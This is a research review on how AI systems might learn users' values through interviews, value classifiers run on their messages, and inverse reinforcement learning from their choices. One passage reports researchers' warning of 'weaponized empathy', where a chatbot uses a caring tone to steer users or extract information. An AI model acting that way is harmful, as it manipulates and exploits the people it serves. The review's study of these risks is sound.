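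Asking questions in a certain order may help a system learn a user's values. Chen and colleagues noticed that people who had just described social aspects of a situation mentioned a value next in 43% of cases. They suggest asking about obstacles first, then preferences, then outcomes and obligations, and finally values. But the 43% comes from a handful of people, because very few participants brought up social aspects in answer to the first question.

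The open questions were also ambiguous, and about 15% of exploratory answers explained why participants had set their goal rather than why they might fail to keep it. Lists did not prevent misunderstandings either. One participant who imagined being too sick for the gym selected "contact frequency", an item about how often people are in touch, as a reason for not going.

### Four levels of misunderstanding

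To choose between activities, an agent also needs to know which ones are possible and how each affects the user's values. *Misalignment in Semantic User Model Elicitation via Conversational Agents* (Berka, Balata and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a voice assistant could learn all this from visually impaired people who needed help finding their way. These users are a good test case because their needs differ greatly. For instance, some cross a street only at traffic lights, and others avoid any street with trams.

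In the first study, seven people talked to the assistant in Czech while a researcher typed in what they said. The assistant asked about different ways of making a journey, the steps each involved and the values each step promoted or demoted. Participants could name any value. In the second study, eight people talked to the assistant in English, and software transcribed their speech. All the participants were native Czech speakers, so some problems in the second study may have come from speaking a foreign language.

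Berka and colleagues found misunderstandings at four levels:

1. Users did not understand the overall structure of the conversation. They lost track of which journey they were discussing, or did not see how values were related to actions.
2. They did not understand the concepts. One participant named the presence of a friend as a value that swimming promoted, but probably meant that a friend's presence made swimming more attractive.
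3. They did not know how to answer. Some named several steps at once when the assistant could accept only one, or did not realise that they could say that no value was relevant.
4. The assistant misunderstood their words. It heard "by foot" as "buy food", and "health" as "house" three times in a row.

A problem at one level often caused another at a lower level. For example, someone who didn't understand that an action could either promote or demote a value tried to answer "both", which the assistant couldn't process. Berka and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the structure and the concepts first.

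In the second study, the conversation was about routes instead of abstract "ways of" doing something, and it covered only two destinations. Instead of answering freely about their values, users were given a list of seven, drawn from the answers in the first study and from earlier research: comfort, health, independence, safety, socialising, time management and wealth. The list gave users an idea of what counted as a value, and most who tried to give a different answer used a synonym for one on the list. The average usability score rose from 38 to 60 out of 100, which is still only marginally acceptable. So many things changed between the studies that the improvement can't be credited to the list alone.

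The assistant repeated what it had understood and asked users to confirm it. This caught some errors, but users confirmed others because they didn't notice them or didn't want to bother correcting the assistant. False information then went into the user model with the user's apparent approval. More frequent checks might not help, because participants in the first study had already found the repetitions slow and annoying.

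Speech recognition and language models have improved a lot since 2022, so errors like "buy food" should now be rarer. But Berka and colleagues expect the first two levels to persist in any conversation about this kind of user model. A user may not know whether the system is asking how important safety is to them or how safe a route is, and so can give a clear answer to the wrong question.

### One option at a time, or two?

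In 2023, five bachelor's students at Delft University of Technology tested different ways of asking how activities affect values. They all used the same four scenarios, such as choosing between water and a sugary drink, first in general and then at a party. Some questions were isolated, covering one option at a time (how healthy is it to drink water?), and others were comparative (how healthy is water compared with soda?). The answers gave each option a score from −10 to +10 for its impact on each value. Participants then reviewed the scores and corrected any that seemed wrong.

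Krupskis (2023), in *Designing Graphical User Interface To Elicit Personal Values*, tested comparative questions in a graphical interface, and Voorneveld (2023), in *The Accuracy of an Audio Interface Designed for Value Elicitation*, tested isolated questions in an audio interface. Each had 15 participants. Both theses also report the results for the other versions:

| Interface | Questions | Average number of corrections | Average total size of corrections |
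|---|---|---|---|
| Graphical | Isolated | 1.3 | 8.0 |
| Graphical | Comparative | 5.3 | 36.9 |
| Text | Isolated | 5.1 | 30.9 |
| Text | Comparative | 0.8 | 9.7 |
| Audio | Isolated | 3.6 | 13.5 |

Isolated questions seem much better in the graphical interface and much worse in text. Krupskis found no convincing explanation for this and suspects differences in procedure. For example, participants who answered comparative questions in text checked their results without supervision, and people who worked alone tended to say they were satisfied sooner. Few corrections may therefore mean either that the numbers were right or that participants didn't check them closely. The participants were also all between 19 and 24 and came from personal networks, so the results may not apply to other users.

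Comparative questions could cause errors in this design because the system recorded only how the two options compared. If someone said that water was much healthier than soda, it recorded +10 for water and −10 for soda. If they found the two equally enjoyable, it recorded 0 for both, even if they loved both. These scores are good enough for choosing between water and soda. They can mislead the system when a third drink becomes available, because a 0 could mean that the user likes the first two a lot or not at all.

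Comparative questions save time. Participants answered 28 of them, compared with 56 isolated questions. But the order of the options can affect the answer, because people tend to think mainly about the first one. For example, asking how enjoyable running is compared with watching a film may produce a different result from asking the reverse.

Over half of Voorneveld's participants found the scenarios so broad that they had to make assumptions to answer. For example, the health effects of a restaurant meal depend on the restaurant and how often someone goes there. Real users could answer about a meal they are planning, which would remove some of this uncertainty.

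These experiments measured impacts, although the theses describe them as eliciting values. Berka and colleagues also asked about weights in their second study, by having users rate the importance of each value from 1 to 10.

### Interviews by language models

A scripted chatbot can do little to clarify a vague answer. In Chen and colleagues' 2025 study, many of the situations that participants described amounted to a lack of time, energy or motivation, and the script had no follow-up question about what had taken up the time. A language model can base its next question on what the user has just said, so it could ask Nora about her children's dinner, a question no script would have included.

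Klingefjord and colleagues built an early interviewer of this kind. They told it to look for values, which they defined precisely as sets of criteria that a person often uses together when making choices and considers part of living well. The language model keeps asking questions until it can write the value down as a "values card", with a title, a short summary and a list of what the person pays attention to when choosing. A card titled "Honest Exchange", for example, lists precise phrasing, details that give a full picture, chances to admit the limits of one's knowledge, and openings for the other person to contribute.

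A values card is easier for users to check than a score. A user can hardly judge whether an honesty score of +0.6 is right, but they can tell whether they care about something a card describes, such as giving the other person an opening. A support agent could also use the card directly, because it describes what to look for in a situation.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method with a representative sample of 500 Americans, who discussed how a chatbot should respond to three deliberately divisive requests, such as one for advice about abortion. Afterwards, 89.1% felt that the process had represented them well. Participants overwhelmingly endorsed their cards and said they had a better idea of what was important to them. The focus groups responded much less warmly to questions about values. This may be because Klingefjord's participants had agreed to an interview about values, whereas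 John's agent brought the subject up when he had just missed a workout. If so, an agent should ask about values in a separate conversation that the user has chosen to have.

The trial was part of a project to find values for AI models to follow across a whole population, so it did not test whether the cards would help an assistant support the person who had written them. Feeling well represented is also weak evidence that a card is accurate. A language model can write an attractive description that many people would accept as their own, just as Berka's participants confirmed statements that were wrong. The evidence would be stronger if people could pick out their own card from several equally well-written ones, or if a card helped predict their later choices.

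The cards also lack weights. When two values conflict, Klingefjord and colleagues look for a third that describes how to balance them, such as when to put honesty before tact. They ask participants which of two values is wiser in a given context, meaning that someone who chooses by it would no longer need the other. A third value can capture a rule that a single weight can't, such as being blunt with colleagues and gentle with friends. But the user has to work out such a rule for each conflict, and most decisions between a run and a party don't have one. For those, a system could ask the user to compare the two cards, which at least describe precisely what each value means to them.

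### Which subjects will the interviewer pursue?

A model that writes its own questions also chooses the topics. If it spends the whole conversation on Nora's family, it may never learn that she cares about financial security. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, found that language models differ considerably in the topics they choose.

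Researchers gave 11 openly available models short arguments about controversial subjects and asked whether each argument was worth pursuing for a particular purpose. An argument's score was the probability that the model assigned to the answer "Yes". For most pairs of models, the correlation between their scores was between 0.20 and 0.60. All the models rated an argument about multi-party systems as worth pursuing when the subject was multi-party systems. But when the subject was opposition to collectivism, three models scored the same argument at 0.97 or more, while three others scored it at or near zero.

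De Lima and Yang then simulated interviews of 100 steps. At each step, a model chose one of seven views to ask about, four of which continued the current subject. The simulated respondent confirmed the view half the time, at random. Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, changed the subject in 29.5% of steps and covered 23 subjects on average. Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from Alibaba, changed it in 56% of steps and covered 45. Nobody had instructed Phi-4-mini to explore subjects in depth or Qwen2.5-14B to cover many of them.

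The models also handled repetition differently. With an instruction that repeated information was less valuable, Qwen2.5-14B's average score for views similar to ones the respondent had already confirmed fell from 0.82 to 0.26. Smaller models such as Qwen2.5-7B showed no such drop. Without the instruction, the drop largely disappeared even in the larger models, although they had access to the earlier answers.

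The simulation doesn't show that two models would produce different value profiles of the same person, because it had no human respondents, the models didn't write any of the questions, and it covered political and social opinions rather than personal values. But it gives developers a reason to check, for example by having several models interview the same users. Developers can also limit any such differences by telling the model which broad areas of life to cover and letting it choose follow-up questions within each one.

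### Leading questions and short answers

The way an interviewer asks a question can influence the answer. Chen and colleagues suggest that the exploratory script may have steered people towards talking about values by asking why something was "important". That is harmless if it reminds people of a value they hold, but not if they adopt the interviewer's explanation because it sounds reasonable. People are more likely to do so when the interviewer is a language model, because it can offer a fluent explanation after they have said only a few words.

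Suppose a user says that he skipped his run because it was raining. He may dislike getting wet, worry about slipping or want to protect a new pair of shoes, so the value behind his decision could be comfort, safety or saving money. The agent considers these equally likely and asks, "So comfort is important to you?" Comfort is important to most people, so he may well say yes whatever his reason was. If he would say yes 90% of the time when comfort was the reason and 70% of the time when it was not, a yes raises the probability that comfort was the reason from 33% to only 39%.

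If the agent asks what bothered him about the rain, he might say that he hates being wet. Suppose the probability of this answer is 60% if comfort was his reason and 3% if it was not. The same calculation now gives a 91% probability that comfort was his reason. These numbers are invented, but an answer in the user's own words is in fact more likely to depend on his actual reason than agreement with a suggestion, which he could give for many reasons.

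Even then, the agent has learned only why he skipped one run. It would over-interpret his answer if it concluded that comfort generally matters more to him than health. He may run in the rain tomorrow, or he may have been for a long swim that morning. The agent can record the rain as today's reason, and comfort as the likely value behind it, and wait for other choices before it changes the weights.

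## Can a system read someone's values from what they write?

Many users have written thousands of messages to friends, colleagues and chatbots. If a system could identify their values from this text, it could build a profile without asking them any questions. It would still need permission to read the messages, and it would have to distinguish what people write about from what they find important.

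### From a passage to a profile

To build a profile from text, a system detects which values a passage is about, estimates whether the writer endorses or rejects them, and combines the results from many passages. Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, trained a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, for each of the first two steps. The first classifier estimates the probability that a post is about each of Schwartz's ten original values. If the probability for a value is above 0.5, the second estimates the post's stance towards it, from −1 for rejection to +1 for endorsement. Averaging over many posts shows how often each value comes up and how favourably people write about it.

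The researchers applied this method to communities on the discussion site Reddit. Posts in the atheism and religion communities mentioned tradition, and the average stance towards it was negative in both. A system that skipped the second step would have counted this criticism as a sign that tradition was important to the writers.

People can also value something they have too little of. Someone who complains about never seeing their children probably cares deeply about family, so a system that read the complaint as a negative stance toward family would record the opposite of what they value. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) uses data in which annotators marked whether a passage presents a value as fulfilled or held back.

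Suppose a user named Sofia writes to a friend: "Dad keeps going on about tradition, but I'm driving six hours on Friday so he won't be alone for the holiday." Sofia mentions tradition as something her father cares about. Her plan expresses care for him, but it doesn't establish that caring is among her most important values. She may be going out of guilt or because it is her turn, and one trip doesn't show what she would give up for him on other weekends.

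Poole and Jahanbakhsh have a language model rate the values in AI-written advice. They try to separate expressing a value from mentioning it by telling the model to rate only the text's recommendations, actions, tradeoffs and reasoning, so that naming a value doesn't raise its score. To find out which values Sofia holds, a system would need many more passages, ideally ones in which she gives up one value for another.

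### From word lists to language models

Early systems counted words associated with each value. If a list links "church" to tradition, "I never set foot in a church" counts as a sign of tradition. *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?* (van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues, 2023) compared a word list with classifiers trained on labelled examples. It used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when a method misses values and when it finds ones that aren't there. The word list scored 0.57 and the best classifier 0.79. But a classifier works best on the kind of text it was trained on. One trained only on arguments scored 0.76 on other arguments and 0.46 on short scenarios about moral decisions.

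Language models can work from a definition of each value, without labelled examples. *EAVIT* (2025) reports that they identify values in text better than earlier methods. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), a language model rated the values in 4,503 posts on X, formerly Twitter. Its ratings typically differed from the annotators' average by 1.45 points, compared with 1.74 for an individual annotator's. So a language model can do this job about as well as a person, but that is a weaker result if people disagree about what a post expresses.

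### How much do readers disagree?

Those ratings came from *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), in which 1,079 Americans rated 5,211 posts from X. Each person rated 30 posts for all nineteen Schwartz values, on a scale from 0 to 6. Although everyone had first completed a training exercise and a test, two people's ratings of the same post correlated at only 0.20 on average. This measure can understate agreement, because most values get a 0 in most posts, so one small difference can change the order considerably. But people did interpret posts differently. When a post pointed out that not all disabilities are visible, all its readers found concern for equality in it and none found tradition, but only some found humility, which they saw in the reminder not to judge too quickly.

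Readers partly see their own values in what they read. For eight of the nineteen values, including achievement, stimulation and both kinds of security, a value's importance to a reader predicted how strongly they saw it in other people's posts.

Shared instructions don't remove such differences. For *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, a separate team annotated the texts in each language, using the same guidelines. The teams found a value in 30% of the French and English sentences but in 86% of the Hebrew ones. The texts may have differed, but a gap this large suggests that the teams also had different ideas of what counts as expressing a value.

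In Epstein and colleagues' study, the language model GPT-4o's agreement with individual readers was 0.17, slightly lower than the readers' agreement with one another. Further training on 600 posts that readers largely agreed about raised the model's agreement to 0.29. A version that also used each reader's answers to 25 calibration questions reached 0.33.

This personalised version predicts what a particular reader will see in a post. A support agent needs to know what the writer finds important, but the study didn't ask the writers. So even perfect agreement with readers would not show that a system had understood the writer.

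### Which values do models mix up?

Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, tested 20 language models on 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten original values. The models ranked the right value first 68.3% of the time and in their top three 89.2% of the time. In about half of the errors, the model chose a value next to the right one on Schwartz's circle, twice as many as expected by chance.

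Several confusions ran mainly in one direction:

| Value in the text | Value the models named | How often | How often in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

A demand for fair treatment of everyone, for example, became a story about kindness to particular people.

Random errors tend to cancel out as a user writes more, but one-way errors do not. Suppose a user writes 60 passages that express universalism and 40 that express benevolence. At the rates in the table, and ignoring all other errors, the system would count about 43 as universalism and 57 as benevolence. It would rank the two values in the wrong order, even with ten times as much text.

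Across all the models, the errors made openness to change look 4.9 percentage points more common than it was, and conservation 3.0 points less common. Ordinary messages may be harder to judge than these texts, which the researchers chose because two other models agreed on the main value. But the 20 models saw only the names of the values, so definitions might have helped them.

The models also differed widely. The best one put the right value first 86% of the time, while another labelled universalism as benevolence in 80% of cases. Developers therefore need to test the model they plan to use, and could correct for its known errors.

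### What can a model learn from a month of casual chat?

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) tested the whole process, from collecting text to producing a values profile. Twenty people chatted for about a month with Day, a chatbot that ran on Claude Sonnet 4. Day was instructed to talk like a good friend, and its instructions did not mention values. Participants wrote about work, food, games and family, and sent an average of 159 messages each. They also filled in the PVQ-RR, a 57-item values questionnaire. A language model then used each person's chats to answer the same items on their behalf.

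On the six-point scale, 30.1% of the model's answers matched the participant's exactly and 63.6% came within one point. The value scores from the model's and participants' answers correlated at about 0.58. The model did better than chance, since two answers picked at random come within one point of each other 44% of the time. But people give most of the portraits high ratings, and a program that always answered 5 would come within one point of every 4, 5 or 6. Much of the agreement may therefore reflect what people have in common.

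Weighted kappa is a better measure of whether the model could tell people apart. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect, and it counts large errors more heavily than small ones.

| Value | Answers within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 79% | 0.41 |
| Benevolence: dependability | 79% | 0.24 |
| Benevolence: caring | 76% | 0.33 |
| Universalism: tolerance | 76% | 0.19 |
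| Self-direction of thought | 75% | 0.01 |
| Self-direction of action | 73% | 0.32 |
| Universalism: nature | 70% | 0.26 |
| Hedonism | 65% | 0.33 |
| Stimulation | 62% | 0.37 |
| Humility | 59% | 0.48 |
| Personal security | 59% | 0.31 |
| Conformity to other people's feelings | 57% | 0.37 |
| Conformity to rules | 57% | 0.12 |
| Universalism: justice | 57% | 0.35 |
| Power over people | 56% | 0.23 |
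| Societal security | 54% | 0.08 |
| Tradition | 54% | 0.15 |
| Face | 51% | 0.07 |
| Power over resources | 49% | 0.11 |

For self-direction of thought, the model's answers were usually close to the participants' own, but they didn't help identify who valued it more. This is partly because participants' three questionnaire answers on this value were so inconsistent (Cronbach's alpha of 0.18) that there was hardly a stable score to predict.

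The model tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition and power. Chetvergov and colleagues' models also leaned towards openness to change and away from conservation, so the bias probably isn't specific to these chats. Yun and colleagues suspect it comes from the models' training data.

Some errors occurred because a subject had never come up. The model gave one participant a 2 for caring about his country's security, for example, where he had answered 5. Other errors came from reading too much into a detail. The model cited another participant's remark about a cheap but good kebab as evidence that he did not care about being wealthy. Language models have improved a great deal since the study took place in the summer of 2025, so this second kind of error should now be rarer, but even a perfect model couldn't find evidence that isn't in the messages.

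The participants were all in their twenties, with an average age of 23, and the researchers recruited them through their own networks. With so few people, the figures for individual values are rough. Yun and colleagues also note that the group may have included few traditional or security-minded people, whose values the model might have misjudged more.

### Did participants recognise themselves?

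Yun and colleagues also had a model answer five questions in each participant's place, such as what responsibility wealthy people have to society. Participants saw four unlabelled answers to each question and rated how much each was like them, from 1 to 6. The researchers converted the average ratings to percentages, with 1 as 0% and 6 as 100%:

| What the model used | Alignment |
|---|---|
| The participant's chats | 77% |
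| The participant's survey scores | 73% |
| Random values | 51% |
| The opposite of the participant's views | 35% |

The model scored only about 0.2 points higher on the six-point scale with the chats than with the survey, and style may explain the difference. A model that has read someone's messages can copy their phrasing and mention their hobbies. Participants judged content and style together, so the ratings don't show that the chats gave the model a better grasp of their values. The small gap is more surprising, since the survey gave the model only nineteen numbers.

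In another blind test, participants chose between two charts of their values, one from their own questionnaire and one from the model's answers. Fifteen of the 20 preferred the chart from their questionnaire. Of the five who preferred the model's, one had misread some of the questions and another tended to pick answers in the middle of the scale. The test is somewhat biased towards the questionnaire, because participants had supplied those answers themselves, but it gives no reason to replace a questionnaire with a month of chat.

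Most participants did not mind seeing their conversations analysed, but 17 of the 20 worried about companies building value profiles. One said that Day had seemed like a person but had been "taking notes" in the background. The chats also contained information about people who had not agreed to take part, such as one participant's mother and another's roommate.

Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a chatbot uses a caring, understanding tone to steer people or get information out of them. The study didn't test such a chatbot, but it did show how persuasive an account of someone's values can be. The participant who had given his country's security a 5 read that the model had given it a 2 because he didn't really think about the subject. He decided that the model was right, although its only evidence was that he hadn't mentioned the subject. The researchers recommend that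 explanations include reasons against the conclusion and links to the messages behind it, and that users be able to see, limit and withdraw what a system infers.

### Different profiles for different relationships

People may come across differently in messages to a chatbot than they do with a parent or a boss. Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Value Faces*, built a system that makes a separate profile for each of a person's relationships. Eighteen people, with a median age of 19.5, supplied 79 chat logs from apps such as WhatsApp and Discord.

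The system splits the message history into conversations wherever two hours pass without a message. A language model rates each of Schwartz's ten original values in each conversation from 1 (the person shows the opposite) to 5 (the person shows it strongly), or answers "no data". In early tests without the "no data" option, models gave low ratings to values that hadn't come up, the same mistake as with the country's security.

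A long argument about a career reveals more than an exchange about where to meet, so the system doesn't count all conversations equally. The language model scores how much each conversation reveals overall and how clearly it shows each value, both from 0 to 100. The weight of a rating is

weight = (0.2 + 0.8 × insight / 100) × confidence / 100

Suppose one conversation gets a 5 for achievement, with an insight score of 90 and a confidence of 80. Another gets a 2, with an insight score of 10 and a confidence of 50. The weights are 0.736 and 0.14, so the combined rating is 4.5, whereas a simple average would be 3.5.

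Koo and colleagues tested whether the profiles differed between relationships by having the system match new conversations to the right person or group using only the value ratings. It succeeded 36.8% of the time, compared with 23.0% by chance. Before seeing any results, participants also said in which of two relationships they showed more of a particular value. When they had an opinion, it matched the system's result 71.2% of the time. The questions covered only the largest differences the system had found, so the system would probably agree with participants less often on smaller ones.

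Participants could often explain the differences. One participant's messages showed more power and less benevolence in a group project he led than in one where he was an ordinary member. Some results were wrong, as when the system mistook an inside joke about a horror film for threatening and religious language. Others were incomplete. One participant texted his friends but phoned his father about anything important, so his messages left out those conversations.

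Koo and colleagues don't treat any of these profiles as the authentic one. They argue that what a person expresses in a relationship is worth knowing in itself, and that a system shouldn't automatically treat it as an imprecise measurement of an underlying value. This is a problem if an agent needs a single profile. If it pools all of a user's messages, the result depends on whom they text most, so someone who messages a boss all day and phones family in the evening will get a profile that mostly reflects work. It would be safer to keep the profiles separate at first and look for values that are strong in all of them. One participant similarly thought that the values that varied in her results showed how she treated different people, and that the ones that stayed the same described her.

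### Do people write about what matters most to them?

Van der Meer and colleagues built value profiles of individual Reddit users by counting how many of their comments related to each value. They assumed that people bring up a value more often if it matters more to them. The main objection is that people write about whatever occupies them. Someone in debt may write about money every day without caring much about wealth, and someone in good health may never mention health but still value it most. A count of mentions can't separate how much a value matters to someone from how often their circumstances bring it up, because it depends on both.

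Several findings support the objection. In van der Meer and colleagues' data, security was the most common value among people who had discussed Brexit, and self-direction among those who had discussed Black Lives Matter. The groups may have different values, but the subjects they discussed probably explain part of the difference. Borenstein and colleagues compared values on Reddit with questionnaire results for 32 countries and found an average correlation of −0.03. This shows that what people post and what people report can be very different. It doesn't show that text is useless, because Reddit users are not typical of their countries, and discussion of tradition in US states' Reddit communities did correlate at 0.63 with how religious the states were.

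The same gap appears in individuals. One participant in Koo and colleagues' study said, "I value Achievement way more than I expressed in conversations." In *Uncovering Value Dynamics in Conversations Using Computational Methods*, Chopra (2025) calls the mismatch between reported and expressed values the "Value Expression Gap".

A gap like this doesn't show which source is wrong. In *Values in Words*, Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015) studied the language, values and behaviour of 767 people. They reported that the usual measures of values are only weakly connected with everyday behaviour, and concluded that people's free writing is more informative. However, their participants were answering open survey questions, so the result supports letting users describe their values in their own words more than it supports searching old messages.

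Yun and colleagues' interviews provide some direct support for the idea that text can reveal values that self-report misses. One participant admitted that a wish to be rich "kind of leaks through" in his chats, although he had told himself he chose his career for other reasons. Another had given caring for nature a 5, while the model gave it a 2. She found the lower score fair, saying she did care about nature but wasn't doing much for it. Both people had just read the model's reasoning, which weakens this evidence. The first was also the man who gave up his view on national security when the model had no evidence at all. The second may have conceded only that she does little for nature, and she could still care about it a great deal.

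The objection applies most strongly to counting topics, and much less to passages in which people describe a choice and what they gave up for it. If a user writes that she turned down a promotion so that she could be home by six, that one message reveals more about her priorities than fifty complaints about money. A system can look for such passages and use them to suggest values, which the user can then confirm or reject. If the messages contain nothing about a value, the system should keep its existing estimate and ask the user about that value when a decision depends on it.

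## Can a system infer someone's values from what they do?

People rarely explain their choices in writing. A map app records which route someone drove and a shop records what they bought, but neither record contains a reason. Economists nevertheless treat choices as evidence of what people want, an idea known as revealed preference that Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938. If someone buys apples when they could have bought pears for the same money, they reveal that they prefer apples.

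To get from preferences to values, a system also needs the impacts of each option. Suppose that it has them, so that only the value weights are missing. (Learning both at once is considerably harder.)

### Working back from choices to weights

Jonas eats in a canteen that serves one healthy dish and one more enjoyable dish each day. The system knows how much healthier the first dish is and how much less he will enjoy it. If health has weight w and enjoyment has weight 1 − w, Jonas should choose the healthy dish whenever

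w × gain in health > (1 − w) × loss of enjoyment

| Day | Gain in health | Loss of enjoyment | Jonas's choice | Weight of health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 3 | 1 | Healthy | Above 0.25 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 3 | Enjoyable | Below 0.75 |
| Wednesday | 2 | 2 | Healthy | Above 0.50 |
| Thursday | 2 | 3 | Enjoyable | Below 0.60 |

After four lunches, the weight of health must be between 0.5 and 0.6. If the canteen had served Monday's dishes every day and Jonas had always chosen the healthy one, the system could infer only that the weight was above 0.25, even after a year. Choices between different dishes narrow the range much faster than the same choice repeated.

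Real people are less consistent. Suppose the canteen serves Monday's dishes every day, and Jonas takes the healthy one 73% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model with a temperature of 1, the healthy dish scores 1 point higher for him, so the weight of health is 0.5. With a temperature of 0.5, it scores only half a point higher, and the weight is 0.375. From these choices alone, the system can't tell whether Jonas cares a lot about health but chooses carelessly, or cares less and chooses carefully. Varied menus help here too. If he is equally likely to take either dish when the gain and the loss are the same size, the weight is 0.5 at any temperature.

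That works only if his errors are random, and many other influences on behaviour are not. Jonas may have chosen the healthy dish on Monday and Wednesday because he has done so every week for years. It may have been cheaper on those days, or the other dish may have sold out before he arrived. The system would see the same choices in each case. Suppose the weight of health is really 0.3. Wednesday's healthy dish then scores 0.8 points less than the other dish, but Jonas will still take it if it comes with a discount worth 1 point to him.

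A system with data on prices can treat saving money as a third value, and one with data on what was available can ignore the days when Jonas had no choice. Habit is harder to detect because it may become visible only when something changes, such as where Jonas eats. Liscio and colleagues mention a more general criticism, that a system can't infer from behaviour alone both a person's values and how rationally they act.

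### Inverse reinforcement learning

In many activities, some steps make sense only because of later ones. For example, a driver may start by heading away from their destination to reach a faster road. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can deal with such sequences. It looks for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour sensible. A reward function scores each action in each situation, and ordinary reinforcement learning starts with one and looks for the behaviour that earns the highest total.

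Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use a weighted sum of impacts as the reward function, so their algorithm has to find only the weights:

1. It starts with arbitrary weights.
2. It calculates how someone with those weights would act.
3. It compares how often this imagined person and the observed person take each action in each situation.
4. It adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, and repeats the process.

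One test of the algorithm used simulated firefighters who weighed professionalism (following good practice) against saving as many people as possible whatever the danger. When given the correct impacts of actions on these two values, the algorithm recovered almost perfectly how much weight the firefighters gave each one.

The algorithm was less successful with simulated drivers on a map of Shanghai, who cared about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. One driver had weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67 for these values, but the algorithm estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. These wrong weights still reproduced the driver's routes exactly. Roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so a preference for fast roads is hard to distinguish from a preference for sustainable ones.

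This mistake does no harm as long as the system only suggests routes. But if the driver asks whether to pay extra for an electric car, the system will count sustainability as a reason to do so, even though the driver gives sustainability no weight.

The firefighters' values were probably easier to infer because the firefighters sometimes took the second-best action, while the drivers always took the best route. How often people take the second-best action shows how much worse they consider it. Both tests were also easier than real life because the algorithm had the simulated people's complete decision rules, which a real system would have to estimate from a limited number of observations.

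### Why different values can lead to the same offer

Behaviour also depends on what other people expect. *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms* (Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues, 2020) studies this with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, demands part of a sum of money and offers the rest to a responder. If the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything.

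The proposers in the study were computer simulations that divided 1,000 units in each round. Each demand was a mixture of two amounts. One was what the proposer's own values recommended, which depended on how much more they cared about wealth than about fairness. The other was the norm, which the proposer estimated as the midpoint between the lowest demand they had seen rejected and the highest they had seen accepted. The formula was

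demand = v × value-based demand + (1 − v) × norm

where v is how much the proposer's own values count compared with the norm.

Suppose a proposer has seen a responder accept a demand of 500 and another reject one of 700. The norm is therefore 600. The proposer now demands 650, which at least three invented profiles could explain:

| Value-based demand | v | Demand if the norm is 600 | Demand if the norm is 675 |
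|---|---|---|---|
| 650 | 1.0 | 650 | 650 |
| 700 | 0.5 | 650 | 688 |
| 850 | 0.2 | 650 | 710 |

The proposer in the last row cares much more about wealth than the proposer in the first row but mostly follows the norm. If the responder accepts the 650, the norm rises to 675, and the next demand will show which profile is right.

A system can predict behaviour almost perfectly without identifying the values that produced it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues gave the observing system the formula and had it try every combination of the two unknown numbers. After four rounds or fewer, an average of 69 combinations fitted equally well. After ten rounds, the system found a single solution for 57.4% of proposers, and more rounds raised this only to about 60%. Yet its predictions of the demands were typically off by less than 0.1 units out of 1,000.

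The researchers tried two remedies that let the system interact with the proposer outside the real game. In one, the system played the responder and chose its replies to expose the proposer to a wider range of acceptances and rejections. This raised the share of single solutions to 86.7% but took an average of 8.2 extra rounds. In the other, the system asked what the proposer would demand next if an earlier reply had been different. This raised the share to 83.5% with only 1.8 questions.

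The simulated proposers answered these what-if questions by applying their formula, so they never made a mistake. A person would have to remember the earlier round and imagine a different outcome, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge could be very demanding. A system also wouldn't know a real person's formula. The researchers fitted theirs to 5,950 demands and replies by real players, but in round ten the simulated proposers still demanded 647 units on average, while people demanded 584.

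### When the person knows that the system is learning

Someone who knows that a system is learning from them can act in ways that make their values clearer. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this situation as a game between a person and a robot. Both players receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward depends on. The robot's aim is to help the person, so if it learns that they want coffee in the morning, it should help them get coffee rather than want some itself.

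Ordinary IRL assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example about office supplies to show that acting this way is not always in the person's interest. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.49 points and a staple at 0.51.

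If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, which are worth 1.02 points. The robot can conclude only that she values a paperclip at less than 0.5. Its best estimate is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 points to her. If she instead makes one paperclip and one staple, the robot concludes that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50 points. Her own work is then worth 0.02 points less, but the robot's is worth 4.1 points more.

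In a simulated navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared people who taught in this way with people who did what was best for them at the time. The robot learned more from the teachers. In one case, the person who wasn't teaching went straight to the best place on the map and stayed there, while the teacher also visited the second-best place.

Teaching works best if the robot expects it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows why, using a task in which a person and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, the person can put the next block on top or at the side. Shape A needs a block at the side, while shape B needs one in each place, in either order. Suppose the person wants shape A, but the robot initially gives it a probability of only 25%. When she puts a block at the side, an ordinary IRL robot raises this to at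 most 40%, however rational it assumes her to be, and goes on to build shape B. A robot that expects her to teach builds shape A, because it infers that someone who wanted shape B would have put the block on top to avoid confusion.

The person may not be trying to teach the system. If Jonas takes the nearest dish because he is late for a meeting, a system that assumes he is teaching it may interpret his choice as a message about his values. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac respond that such a robot still gives people more control, because it reacts more strongly to what they do. This is a good answer for building blocks, where people can see the result immediately. It is less convincing for a value profile, because one misinterpreted lunch choice could affect advice about other matters for months.

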